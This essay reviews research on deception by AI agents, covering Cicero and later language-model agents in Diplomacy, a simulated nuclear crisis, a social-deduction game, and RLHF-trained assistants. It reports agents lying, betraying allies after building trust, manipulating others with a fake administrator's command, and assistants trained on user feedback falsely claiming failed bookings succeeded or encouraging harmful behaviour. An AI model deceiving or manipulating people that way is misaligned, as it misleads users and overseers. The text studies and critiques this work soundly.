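Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject Meta's claim and call Cicero "an expert liar". Their main evidence comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against human players. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the two of them could attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, and argue that Cicero had not just changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it reassured England.

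They also describe Cicero betraying agreements that it may have meant to keep at first. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first.

Their last example is a plain falsehood. After Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

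*We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Meta's research article mentioned none of these incidents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats the charge of premeditated deception as fact. When the journal *Patterns* published the work by Park and colleagues in 2024, Courthouse News quoted Park as saying that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception". Meta replied in a statement to the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. In that statement, Meta did not dispute the transcripts or defend the claim of honesty.

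The transcripts are good evidence that Cicero misled people and benefited from it. In game 438141, it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The transcripts are weaker evidence that Cicero planned the deception in advance, because its planning program chooses orders for the current turn and cannot represent a fake alliance. An intent is a list of orders, so it also cannot express a promise to defend England if somebody invades, and Cicero could not check that promise against its plan.

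The language model could have produced the reassurance by imitating people. Its input includes all of Cicero's conversations, and people often reassure a neighbour they have just agreed to attack. The order of the messages doesn't rule out a change of plan either. Cicero plans again after every message, so it could have switched to peace with England and then back to the attack.

But the value filter may have helped select the reassurance. If Cicero was planning to attack that turn, the filter would have given a high score to any draft that made England less likely to defend itself. In that case, Cicero did favour the reassurance because it would leave England exposed. Knowing the intents behind each message would help settle this, but Park and colleagues show only selected messages.

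They also cite a stronger claim than the one in Meta's article. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said in 2022 that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. His claim is hard to reconcile with Cicero's design, which lets it plan an attack on any player, including an ally, whenever the attack has the highest value.

### Counting broken promises

Selected transcripts cannot show how often Cicero misled people. In their 24 games, where people knew they would face an AI, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments, meaning stated moves that the speaker then did not make. If player i tells player j that it will make move a, the measure is

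BC = 1 if a ∉ Fᵢ, and otherwise BC = 0

where Fᵢ is the set of orders that player i finally gave. The measure ignores what the speaker meant at the time, so Austria's promise about Bulgaria would count. Wongkamjan and colleagues regard such a case as deception even without any deceptive intent, because the listener acts on a false belief. They also asked people to mark each message they received as true or a lie.

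| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Messages the recipient marked as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 53 of 6,960 (0.76%) | 1,005 of 6,960 (14.4%) |
| Person to a person | 35 of 2,276 (1.5%) | 162 of 2,276 (7.1%) |

Cicero broke its commitments half as often as human players did, but people marked its messages as lies twice as often as those of human players. Both comparisons are less informative than they seem.

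The program that detected broken commitments had a precision of 0.51, so about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Its recall was 0.71, so it missed 29 per cent of the real cases. If these error rates were the same for all senders, Cicero would still break commitments half as often as other senders. If false alarms were equally common in everyone's messages, it would break them about a third as often.

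The comparison depends more on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per game. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a person did, and extra small talk lowers the rate per message. Per game, the detector found almost as many broken commitments for each Cicero agent (about 1.3) as for each person (about 1.4), counting commitments to all recipients.

The detector also recognises only commitments to particular moves. In one game, it missed a betrayal by a person playing Italy, who broke an alliance with Cicero, playing Turkey. It would probably also miss Cicero's promise to defend England or to keep a zone free of troops. The low count is therefore consistent with the transcripts that Park and colleagues found.

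The number of messages that recipients marked as lies measures suspicion more than lying. Senders also marked their own lies, and people admitted to 45 in their messages to each other, of which recipients spotted five. Among these messages between people, only 3 per cent of those that recipients marked as lies really were lies, compared with 2 per cent of all messages. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they recognised it as an AI, or because its errors and sudden changes of plan looked like lies.

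People were also less honest with Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it, about 5 per cent, as lies. Lee quotes May, the study's co-author, as saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Park and colleagues reached almost the opposite verdict.

### What counts as deception?

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth. They chose this definition so it would not depend on whether an AI literally has beliefs or goals.

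Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a stricter definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward, Everitt and colleagues. A speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if

- the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
- the listener believes the proposition, which is false;
- the speaker does not believe it.

The definition bases belief and intention on behaviour, so it can apply to a program. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

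Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a defender, who is strong 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker, who wants to attack only a weak defender. The attacker sees only whether the defender stands firm or retreats. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits it, which for a weak defender is retreating. A weak defender who stands firm scares off the attacker and gets 2 points, while one who retreats is attacked and gets 1. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and get 3, so it stands firm only to prevent the attack, and it does this by deceiving the attacker about its strength.

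In the earlier example of an attack on Venice, the value filter discards drafts that hint at Cicero's plan, and Cicero sends Italy a remark about Russia. Italy leaves Venice undefended, which it would not have done had it known the plan, so it has a false belief. Cicero's orders show that it does not share this belief. The filter discarded the hints because of their effect on Italy. If Italy's orders had been fixed, all the drafts would have scored the same and Cicero might have sent any of them. Cicero therefore deceives Italy under the formal definition, even if the remark about Russia is true.

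By contrast, the broken promise about Bulgaria is not deception unless the value filter discarded a draft that would have corrected it. When Cicero makes the promise, it plans to give the support, so its message to Italy accurately states its plan. By the deadline its plan has changed, but it does not stay silent for the effect on Italy, because the model that determines whether to write does not use the plan.

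The girlfriend excuse also seems to lack the required intention. The language model probably copied the kind of excuse people give, and there is no sign that Cicero chose it for its effect. Meta was responsible for the player's more important false belief, that Cicero was a person. Brown and colleagues did not tell players which games included an AI, partly to test whether Cicero could pass as human and partly because they expected people to treat a known AI differently. They told the players after the experiment.

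| Case | Formal definition | Definition by Park and colleagues | Counted as a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value filter hides an attack | Deception | Deception | No |
| A new plan overturns a sincere promise | Usually not deception | Deception, if it happens regularly | Yes |
| Cicero invents a girlfriend | Probably not deception | Deception, if part of a pattern | No |

Under the formal definition, Cicero's clearest deception is the case in which it writes nothing false, because the value filter selects messages for their effects and so supplies the intention. Message planning can therefore lead to deception even in a system that never states a falsehood, if the system gains from what the listener doesn't know.

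### When breaking agreements pays

A system that plans further ahead than Cicero might also learn when to break its word. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy agents that agree on formal contracts instead of writing English. A contract restricts the moves two players may make on the next turn, so an agent can check afterwards whether the other player complied.

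Agents that could make contracts and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate, but they were easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues built a deviator that agrees to a contract, assumes that its partner will comply, simulates several moves, and picks the best one whether or not the contract allows it. Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

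The researchers then gave the honest agents two kinds of defence. Some stopped making contracts with any player that had broken one. Others punished the offender for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximise

Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the offender's, and α, which they set to 1, is the weight on harming the offender. Punishment worked better. When most of the players punished broken contracts, deviators won less often than the players who kept theirs.

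Next, Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to play against six punishing agents. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tested different combinations of thresholds for these two conditions, running more than 40,000 games for each. The best version kept 99.7 or 99.8 per cent of its contracts, depending on the negotiation rules. Under one set of rules, it first broke a contract on turn 82 on average, in games of about 101 turns, and it won 53 per cent of the games in which it broke one.

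Punishment thus made the deviator honest nearly all the time, but only because honesty was to its advantage. A partner could have learned little from its 99.8 per cent record about what it would do near the end of a game. Similar caution applies to Cicero's low rate of broken commitments, although Cicero cannot deliberately build trust for a later betrayal, because it scores messages only by their effect on the current turn.

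The deterrent also has limits. The tuned deviator still won 1 to 2 per cent more often than the agents that punished it, and an agent that punishes another player lowers its own chances of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that agents that keep learning may therefore stop punishing, or start to break contracts themselves.

### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Punishment comes only after an agreement has been broken. *Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, describes a way to warn players beforehand. The method uses three differences between the values that Cicero's value network assigns to possible moves.

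Suppose that Austria asks Italy to send its army from Venice to Tyrolia, and promises to leave Venice alone. The table uses invented values.

| Measure | Question | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | How much does Italy gain by agreeing if Austria keeps its promise? | 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03 |
| Switch | How much does Italy lose if it agrees and Austria takes Venice? | 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 |
| Edge | How much does Austria gain from Italy's agreement if it attacks Venice? | 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 |

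The offer is attractive to Italy, but it is dangerous if Austria is lying, and Austria would gain from the lie. A classifier combines numerical measures of these three things with the text of the message to predict whether it is a lie.

In a test on 1,000 messages from games between people, the senders had marked 80 messages as lies. The classifier flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, giving it a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.24. Llama 3, asked to judge the messages directly, caught 55 per cent of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, so more than nine in ten of its warnings were wrong. On a larger set of games from Meta, human reviewers compared senders' promises with their final orders and confirmed 73 per cent of the classifier's warnings.

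The three values measure whether a player has an opportunity and a motive to deceive, but an honest ally may have both. This happened in the smaller test's one false alarm, where Germany could have profited from going back on an offer it had made to Russia but kept its word.

The method also depends on finding a specific proposal in the message. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate into moves. When the researchers corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 0.30. The method would therefore be of little use against a player who talks about something else, as Cicero did before an attack on Venice.

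## How do later language-model agents plan their Diplomacy messages?

Cicero's developers built separate programs for its predictions, scores and filters, so they can describe exactly what it calculates before it sends a message. Most later agents leave all this work to one general-purpose language model, like those behind commercial chatbots. Ordinary software describes the board to the model in text, and the model writes its reasoning, messages and orders. No other program predicts the recipient's moves or estimates what a position is worth. If such an agent plans its messages, it does so in its written reasoning or in calculations inside the model that are hard to inspect.

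Some of these agents have no messages to plan. DipLLM (2025), for example, plays only no-press Diplomacy, where it beats Cicero's move-making.

### Messages first, orders later

*Democratizing Diplomacy* presents a harness, software that lets almost any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. Its developer, Alex Duffy, wrote in the online publication Every that he wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. Even fairly small models can finish a game for about $1.

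For each unit, the software lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player could capture. For an Italian army in Venice, the text might show that Tyrolia is empty and that an Austrian fleet is in neighbouring Trieste. The model also receives notes from its own earlier turns, including a private diary, a list of goals and a label for each other player (enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally). These labels are the closest thing the agent has to a model of the other players, but "friendly" does not specify what that player will do this turn or how a particular message would change it.

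A turn then has three steps:

1. All players write messages at the same time, usually over several rounds.
2. After a round, each model summarises what the players agreed, states which orders it intends to give, and updates its labels and goals.
3. Each model reasons about its orders and submits them.

In the message prompt, the developers ask the model for "strategic messages to advance your interests" and tell it to answer recent messages first. The model returns only each message's text and recipient. The developers do not ask it to predict the recipient's reaction or to write and compare alternative drafts. A model may still consider the recipient's reaction as it writes, but the harness neither requires this nor checks for it.

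The agent also has no value network. Its prompt includes the goal of controlling 18 supply centres, and small changes to the prompt can change its play a great deal. With the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59 per cent of the time. When the developers made the prompt more aggressive, writing that holding had a "0% win rate" and calling the units conquistadors, the rate of hold orders fell to 24 per cent. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France with the aggressive prompt, compared with three of ten before.

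Unlike Cicero, the model writes its messages before it chooses its orders, so its promises may not match any plan. Its summary of the conversation is the main link between its messages and its orders. The developers warn the model that it won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, and ask it to note in the summary any moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them".

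These summaries could help distinguish lies from changes of plan. If a model writes that it will not keep a promise, the promise may still have been sincere, because the model wrote the summary after making it. But if the model then repeats the promise in the next round, a change of plan can't easily explain the repetition.

### How often the models break promises

The developers tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared them with France's orders on the same turn. The table shows the percentage of each kind of promise that the second copy judged France to have broken.

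| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The average share of all promises that were broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2. These figures are not directly comparable with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, because that was a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise. The two studies also defined a broken commitment differently.

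*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises, since they keep those that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out. France can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must give an order that exactly matches another player's move. The game software rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders in the main tests, and support orders were often invalid. The judge counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, so some of these apparent betrayals were probably mistakes.

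Broken promises of defence and neutrality are better evidence of unreliability, because a player usually has to do something to break them. Kimi-K2 was much less reliable than Gemini on these promises. Joint attacks made up nearly twice as large a share of Kimi-K2's promises as of Gemini's, but this explains little of the overall gap in reliability. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 per cent of them.

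The judge is a further source of error. When the developers had three copies of GPT-4o judge 50 messages, the copies agreed 84 per cent of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 68 per cent agreement, given how often each answer occurred. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a human reader would reach the same verdicts.

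A broken promise does not show that the model planned its message by predicting the listener's response. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and told Italy to pull its armies back from Tyrolia and Venice. It promised that if Italy complied, France would move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps, and it threatened to attack with all its forces if Italy refused. Italy complied, and three turns later France used the army in Tuscany to invade.

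Kimi-K2 may have planned the attack when it wrote the ultimatum, or it may have noticed the opportunity later. The attack looks like a trap because Italy's consent put the army in the right place. But in the diary entry that the developers quote, written at the time of the invasion, Kimi-K2 explains why moving from Tuscany to Rome would hurt Italy without mentioning the agreement or any earlier expectation that Italy would give in.

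### When researchers choose the method of persuasion

The developers also replayed a single turn to compare methods of persuasion. All the other players began the turn regarding Turkey as an enemy, and a model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve its standing using an assigned method: reason, apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command. Three models took turns playing Turkey, with 20 trials for each method, and Mistral-Small played everyone else.

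An attempt counted as a success if the recipient stopped labelling Turkey an enemy. The fake command worked 31 per cent of the time and lying 11 per cent. Apologies also did better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which succeeded so rarely that they may have had no effect. In an earlier version of the study, the developers concluded that models in general are vulnerable to manipulation by other AI systems. They had tested only one kind of recipient, which is too few to support that conclusion. The published version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* limits the claim to Mistral-Small "and possibly other models".

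The prompt for this experiment comes closest to an instruction to plan messages. It includes a warning to the persuader that other players will expect manipulation, and instructions to take this into account and try different approaches with different players. Because the developers chose the method, the results do not show whether a model could have predicted which method would work. The experiment also measured labels rather than orders, and a player who now calls Turkey "unfriendly" may attack it anyway.

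Messages may also influence the sender's own play. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with other players even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2 did not. When the developers removed all messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the harness's scoring system. With messages, the gap was only 0.65 points. The developers suggest that o3's good relations made it less likely to take territory from its allies. But judging by the reported p-values, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

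### Richelieu reasons about other players' intentions

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does more to model the players it writes to. At the start of a turn, it asks a language model what the other countries are trying to do, which one it most needs to weaken, and which would make a good ally. The agent then sets a goal for the next few turns, such as containing Russia.

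Before replying to a message, Richelieu works through five questions:

- Is the other player lying?
- What does the other player really intend?
- Is the other player an enemy?
- Is it necessary to deceive them?
- Is it necessary to change the relationship?

To judge whether a player is lying, the agent compares the player's message with the intentions it has already inferred for that player. It also uses a score for the player's past honesty and looks up similar situations in its memory.

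Guan and colleagues say that the negotiator reaches its goals by "manipulating other's intentions", but their system has no step that predicts how a recipient would respond to a particular draft or compares drafts. It estimates the current intentions of a recipient, such as Italy, and relies on the language model to choose words that would change them.

In one example, Richelieu plays Germany, and England proposes peace and a joint attack on France. Richelieu suspects that England wants to draw German units away from the north. It pretends to accept, but also tells France that it is willing to stop fighting, so that France can concentrate on defending against England. England then attacks Belgium and fails, because the German unit there has not moved. Richelieu judged England's intentions and decided to deceive it, but the example doesn't show whether Richelieu also worked out how England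 would react to the acceptance, or simply wrote the kind of reply that people write when they are playing along.

The researchers tested how well the agent reads intentions by having it play all seven countries, four with GPT-4 and three with Llama 3. They compared the goals it attributed to other players with the goals those players had set. With GPT-4, the agent identified the goals correctly about 75 per cent of the time. Human intentions would probably be harder to infer, since all the players here set their goals by the same procedure. The test also measured only how well the agent infers existing intentions, while planning a message depends on predicting how the message would change them.

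Unlike Cicero's language model, Richelieu learns from results. It plays against copies of itself, stores the messages and orders from each turn, and later rates its goals by how the game developed. Before this practice, it was fighting Austria while Russia was close to defeating Turkey. It rejected Austria's request for peace, and Russia won. After the practice, in a similar position, it proposed peace itself and promised to help Austria against England. The message changed because Richelieu had learned to pursue a different goal. The ratings cover goals and not wording, so it cannot learn from them which of two ways of offering peace works better.

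In games with three copies of Richelieu and four of Cicero, adding the negotiation questions to a simpler version of Richelieu raised its win rate from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent and reduced its defeats from 65 to 57 per cent. The questions help it detect lies as well as write messages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better messages. The complete agent won slightly more often than Cicero, with a win rate of 6.8 per cent versus 6.0 in one arrangement of seats and 6.7 versus 6.1 in the other. The researchers usually ran 1,000 games per comparison, and chance could produce gaps of this size in that many games.

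### Copying the messages of players who were winning

An agent could also imitate tactics that seem to work for people. All eight tactics that Li and colleagues studied in human games were associated with gains in supply centres, but not all of these associations remained in a regression that controlled for how much players wrote. Discussing moves and building rapport had the largest positive coefficients, while reassuring the other player and sharing information about third parties had negative ones.

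The researchers also gave three language models 1,000 situations from these games and had each write a reply to the last message. They prompted each model to negotiate so that the other player would make moves that benefited the model, now or later. They were asking the models to choose words for their effects, but the prompt included no forecast of the other player's response and no comparison of drafts.

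All three models' replies contained less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than human replies. Even after extra training, the models seldom joked, teased or admitted uncertainty as people do. The model that wrote least like a person was one whose developers had focused on reasoning in mathematics and programming.

To bring the models closer to human style, Li and colleagues trained them on 18,420 messages from periods in which the players were gaining supply centres. This weakly selects messages by their results, so the trained models could favour wording that accompanied success, even if they never predict a reader's reaction. But the method does not separate gains due to the messages from gains due to good moves or a weak neighbour. The training made the models' tactics more human, but the researchers did not have them play any games, so it is unclear whether it made them more successful.

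### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

None of these agents had to record a forecast of another player's next move before choosing what to tell that player. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included this step in a different game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal.

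The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale not shown to the models. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled a little under three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time.

Claude's signals matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. At higher levels of conflict, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust to exploit it later, and writes that Claude openly acknowledged this strategy.

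The passage he quotes does not support this. The models had to explain any difference between their forecast and their action, and Claude explains there that it is escalating beyond the action it predicted from its opponent because its own position is catastrophic. The passage does not mention Claude's signal, its earlier honesty or what the opponent would believe. Claude's behaviour is consistent with a plan to build trust, but it could equally have been honest while the stakes were low and become more aggressive when it started to lose.

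Payne's claim that GPT-5.2 turned a reputation for restraint into a weapon has the same problem. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a serious escalation on turn 18 but took only a mild action. On turn 19, it signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose one, which a random accident in the simulation then turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had expected another bluff, but its mistake does not show that GPT-5.2 had planned for it. GPT-5.2's last signal was true, and the explanation Payne quotes concerns military targets and the approaching deadline, not its reputation.

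In other cases, what a model wrote about itself had no visible influence on its choice. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A forecast can also have no effect on which signal the model picks, even if it is accurate and made before the signal.

The game is also a limited test of message planning. Both players choose their signals and actions at the same time, so a signal can influence the opponent only on later turns. The models, however, predicted only the opponent's current action. A useful forecast for choosing a signal would compare what the opponent might do on the next turn after a threat and after a reassurance.

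### Schemes that depend on what others will believe

Newer models give more convincing examples. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had language models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a hidden evil team tries to survive votes by the other players. The strongest model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Based on its rating, it would win about 92 per cent of games against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

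In one game, GPT-6 Astra controlled the evil team, whose leader was posing as an investigator. A teammate privately suggested that the leader accuse him. He pointed out that if the others executed him, a good player might have the power to discover that he was evil, which would make the leader look honest. This happened, and the leader became the most trusted player at the table. The evil team won.

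This example is better evidence of message planning than a general remark about an opponent's character. The teammate predicted how a particular accusation would change what other players believed and gave that change as the reason for making it, and the leader then made it. The accusation would have made little sense otherwise, because the team lost a member as a result. However, Patel picked the example because it was striking, so it shows that a model can plan this way but not how often it does. The prediction explains the decision to accuse the teammate but not the choice of wording, since many different accusations would have served the purpose.

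### Testing whether a forecast shapes the message

The table compares the systems whose prompts or procedures the researchers describe in enough detail.

| System | What it predicts before writing | Does a separate step score the predicted response? | Does it choose among drafts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | The recipient's orders after each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Richelieu | Other players' present intentions | No | No |
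| Agents in *Democratizing Diplomacy* | No prediction required | No | No |
| Negotiators tested by Li and colleagues | No prediction required | No | No |
| Models tested by Payne | The opponent's next action | No | No |

Cicero is designed so that its predictions affect which message it sends. In the other systems, a language model might write "Italy will probably accept if I offer Bulgaria" and then make the offer, but the sentence alone is weak evidence that the forecast led to the offer. The model might have made the same offer anyway, because players in Austria's position often do, and it may have written the forecast because people commonly give such reasons.

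A better test would change the forecast and see whether the message changes. Suppose a model plays Austria and is trying to get Italian support for a move into Bohemia. Researchers could stop the game just before Austria writes and add one of two forecasts, chosen at random, to the model's notes. In one, Italy will help only if it gets a firm offer about Bulgaria. In the other, Italy distrusts firm offers and responds better to a vague, friendly message. The board, the conversation and Austria's goals would stay the same.

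A language model's wording varies between attempts, so the researchers would need many messages for each forecast. If 70 per cent of messages contained a firm offer under one forecast and 50 per cent under the other, about 93 messages per forecast would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Generating these messages would be much cheaper than testing Cicero's value filter on people. The harness's developers put the cost of replaying a moment 120 times at less than $10. None of the studies described here reports such a comparison.

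The two sets of messages might differ only because the model repeats its notes, since the notes that recommend a firm offer contain the words "firm offer". To test this, the researchers could keep the forecast and reverse the goal, for instance by changing Austria's plans so that Italian support into Bohemia would hinder them. The model should then stop making the offer if it chooses its words for their effects, but continue if it is repeating its notes.

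Another useful test would be to tell the model playing Austria that Italy has already submitted its orders and cannot change them. If the model still writes the same message, it probably wasn't choosing its words to influence Italy's orders that turn. It might still be trying to win Italy's trust for later turns, so the test would work best on the last turn of a game.

All of these tests rely on a forecast that the model can read, so they would miss a model that anticipates Italy's reaction without writing anything down. To look for this, researchers could create two versions of the earlier conversation, one in which Italy accepted firm offers and one in which it ignored them, and ask for a message with no written reasoning. If the messages differ, the model is using what it knows about Italy. It might be predicting Italy's response, or it might have learned from human conversations that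 people repeat whatever worked before. Reversing Austria's goal would also help distinguish these explanations, because a habit of repeating successful offers should persist even when Austria no longer wants Italy to accept.

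## Do assistants that answer questions already choose words this way?

Cicero itself has been used as an assistant. Gu and colleagues gave Cicero the board and a human player's conversations, then showed the player the orders and messages it would have used in their place. The player could copy, change or ignore this advice, and Cicero updated it whenever the player sent a message.

### Cicero as an adviser

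The experiment covered 12 games, 41 players and 117 hours of play. Some players were Diplomacy veterans and others had never played before. On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

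The low rates for messages probably understate Cicero's influence, because players often sent a suggestion in their own words. The rates for moves may overstate it, because about 80 per cent of the orders novices had in mind at the start of a turn already matched Cicero's advice. A novice who accepted the advice may therefore have changed very little. The match had fallen by about 10 per cent by the end of the turn, and Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly.

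Players gained slightly more supply centres with advice than without it. In a regression, the coefficient for having no advice was about −0.05 centres per turn. Players who received both kinds of advice did best, while those who received only message advice did slightly worse than average. Chance could explain differences this small. If a player's centre count typically varies by 0.7 from turn to turn, an average over a quarter of the 1,070 player turns is uncertain by about 0.04.

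If Cicero advises the person playing Italy to ask Turkey for support, the suggested message is meant to influence Turkey, and Cicero generates it much as it would its own. But nothing in the system that Gu and colleagues describe predicts whether Italy's player will take the advice, or favours advice that the player is more likely to take.

Cicero's advice aims to improve the player's position, but it can still miss what the player wants. When players said they were interested in an alliance, Cicero sometimes recommended moves that the prospective ally would consider hostile. In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw, and Russia asked why. Cicero suggested replies that deflected the question. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for support instead, and held Warsaw.

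### How training can do the choosing

A general assistant can choose its words for their effects without anything like Cicero's value filter, because the selection can happen during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people respond to an assistant's words by comparing or rating its replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely.

This training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With such a penalty, the ideal result follows the same rule as piKL:

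π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where

- π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing reply y;
- π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing it;
- r(y) is the average reward for that reply;
- β sets the price of moving away from the original model, as λ does in piKL.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. (The numbers are invented.) Before training, it admits the failure 90 per cent of the time and falsely claims success 10 per cent of the time. Users can't see what happened, so the false claim earns an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the admission. With β at 0.1, the odds of a false claim after training are

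(0.10 / 0.90) × exp((0.8 − 0.2) / 0.1) = 0.111 × 403 ≈ 45

so the trained model would claim success about 98 per cent of the time. It doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction when it writes this. Like the salesperson who keeps the phrases that sold, the finished system can work without an explicit response model, because users' reactions have already shaped its habits.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down. A booking assistant trained on this feedback learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

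In another test, simulated users talked to the assistant about problems such as drug use. Only 2 per cent were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The trained model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The formula helps explain why this happened even though gameable users were rare. If a model can recognise a kind of user, the formula applies separately to its conversations with them, so the other 98 per cent of users don't affect which reply earns the most reward in those conversations.

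The model's written reasoning explained poorly why it behaved this way. When Williams and colleagues asked the trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Although its training had not involved any written reasoning, it had changed the reasons the model gave as well as its replies.

Filtering the training data did not reliably solve the problem. When another language model removed conversations it classified as harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but still learned to talk users out of booking.

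The simulated users responded as the researchers had prompted them to, so the results show what behavior training can produce if some users reward bad advice, but not how often this happens in assistants that people use.

### Rating advice after the outcome

A later experiment with real people supports part of this concern. A customer who rates a shopping assistant straight after the conversation has to guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant's words influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated shop. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products whose features only the assistant can see.

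The researchers gave each customer a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

When Liang and colleagues trained models on immediate ratings, the ratings rose but customers did worse. In one case, the model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

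The alternative method adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer reads the assistant's replies and either buys one of the three products or buys nothing. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television meets the requirement. The simulated customer is the response model, and the score is the customer's satisfaction once the outcome is known. The model that simulates the outcome does not need to see the assistant's replies, so a flattering description cannot affect whether the simulated television meets the requirement.

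Liang and colleagues tested two assistants, one trained with each method, on 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Customer's score | Regretted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the assistants almost equally, although one had served them much worse. A developer looking only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. The researchers assigned the requirements and prepared the replies in advance, so the exact percentages may not hold for people shopping for themselves.

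The new method still selects replies partly for their effect on the customer's decision. Because it rewards decisions that turn out well, it can reward a false statement that leads to a good purchase. Suppose the assistant falsely says that two suitable televisions lack 8K resolution, so the customer buys the third, the cheapest suitable one. The customer may never discover the lie and would have good reason to be satisfied. In practice, the method made models more truthful, even on tests unrelated to shopping, but the reward does not guarantee this.

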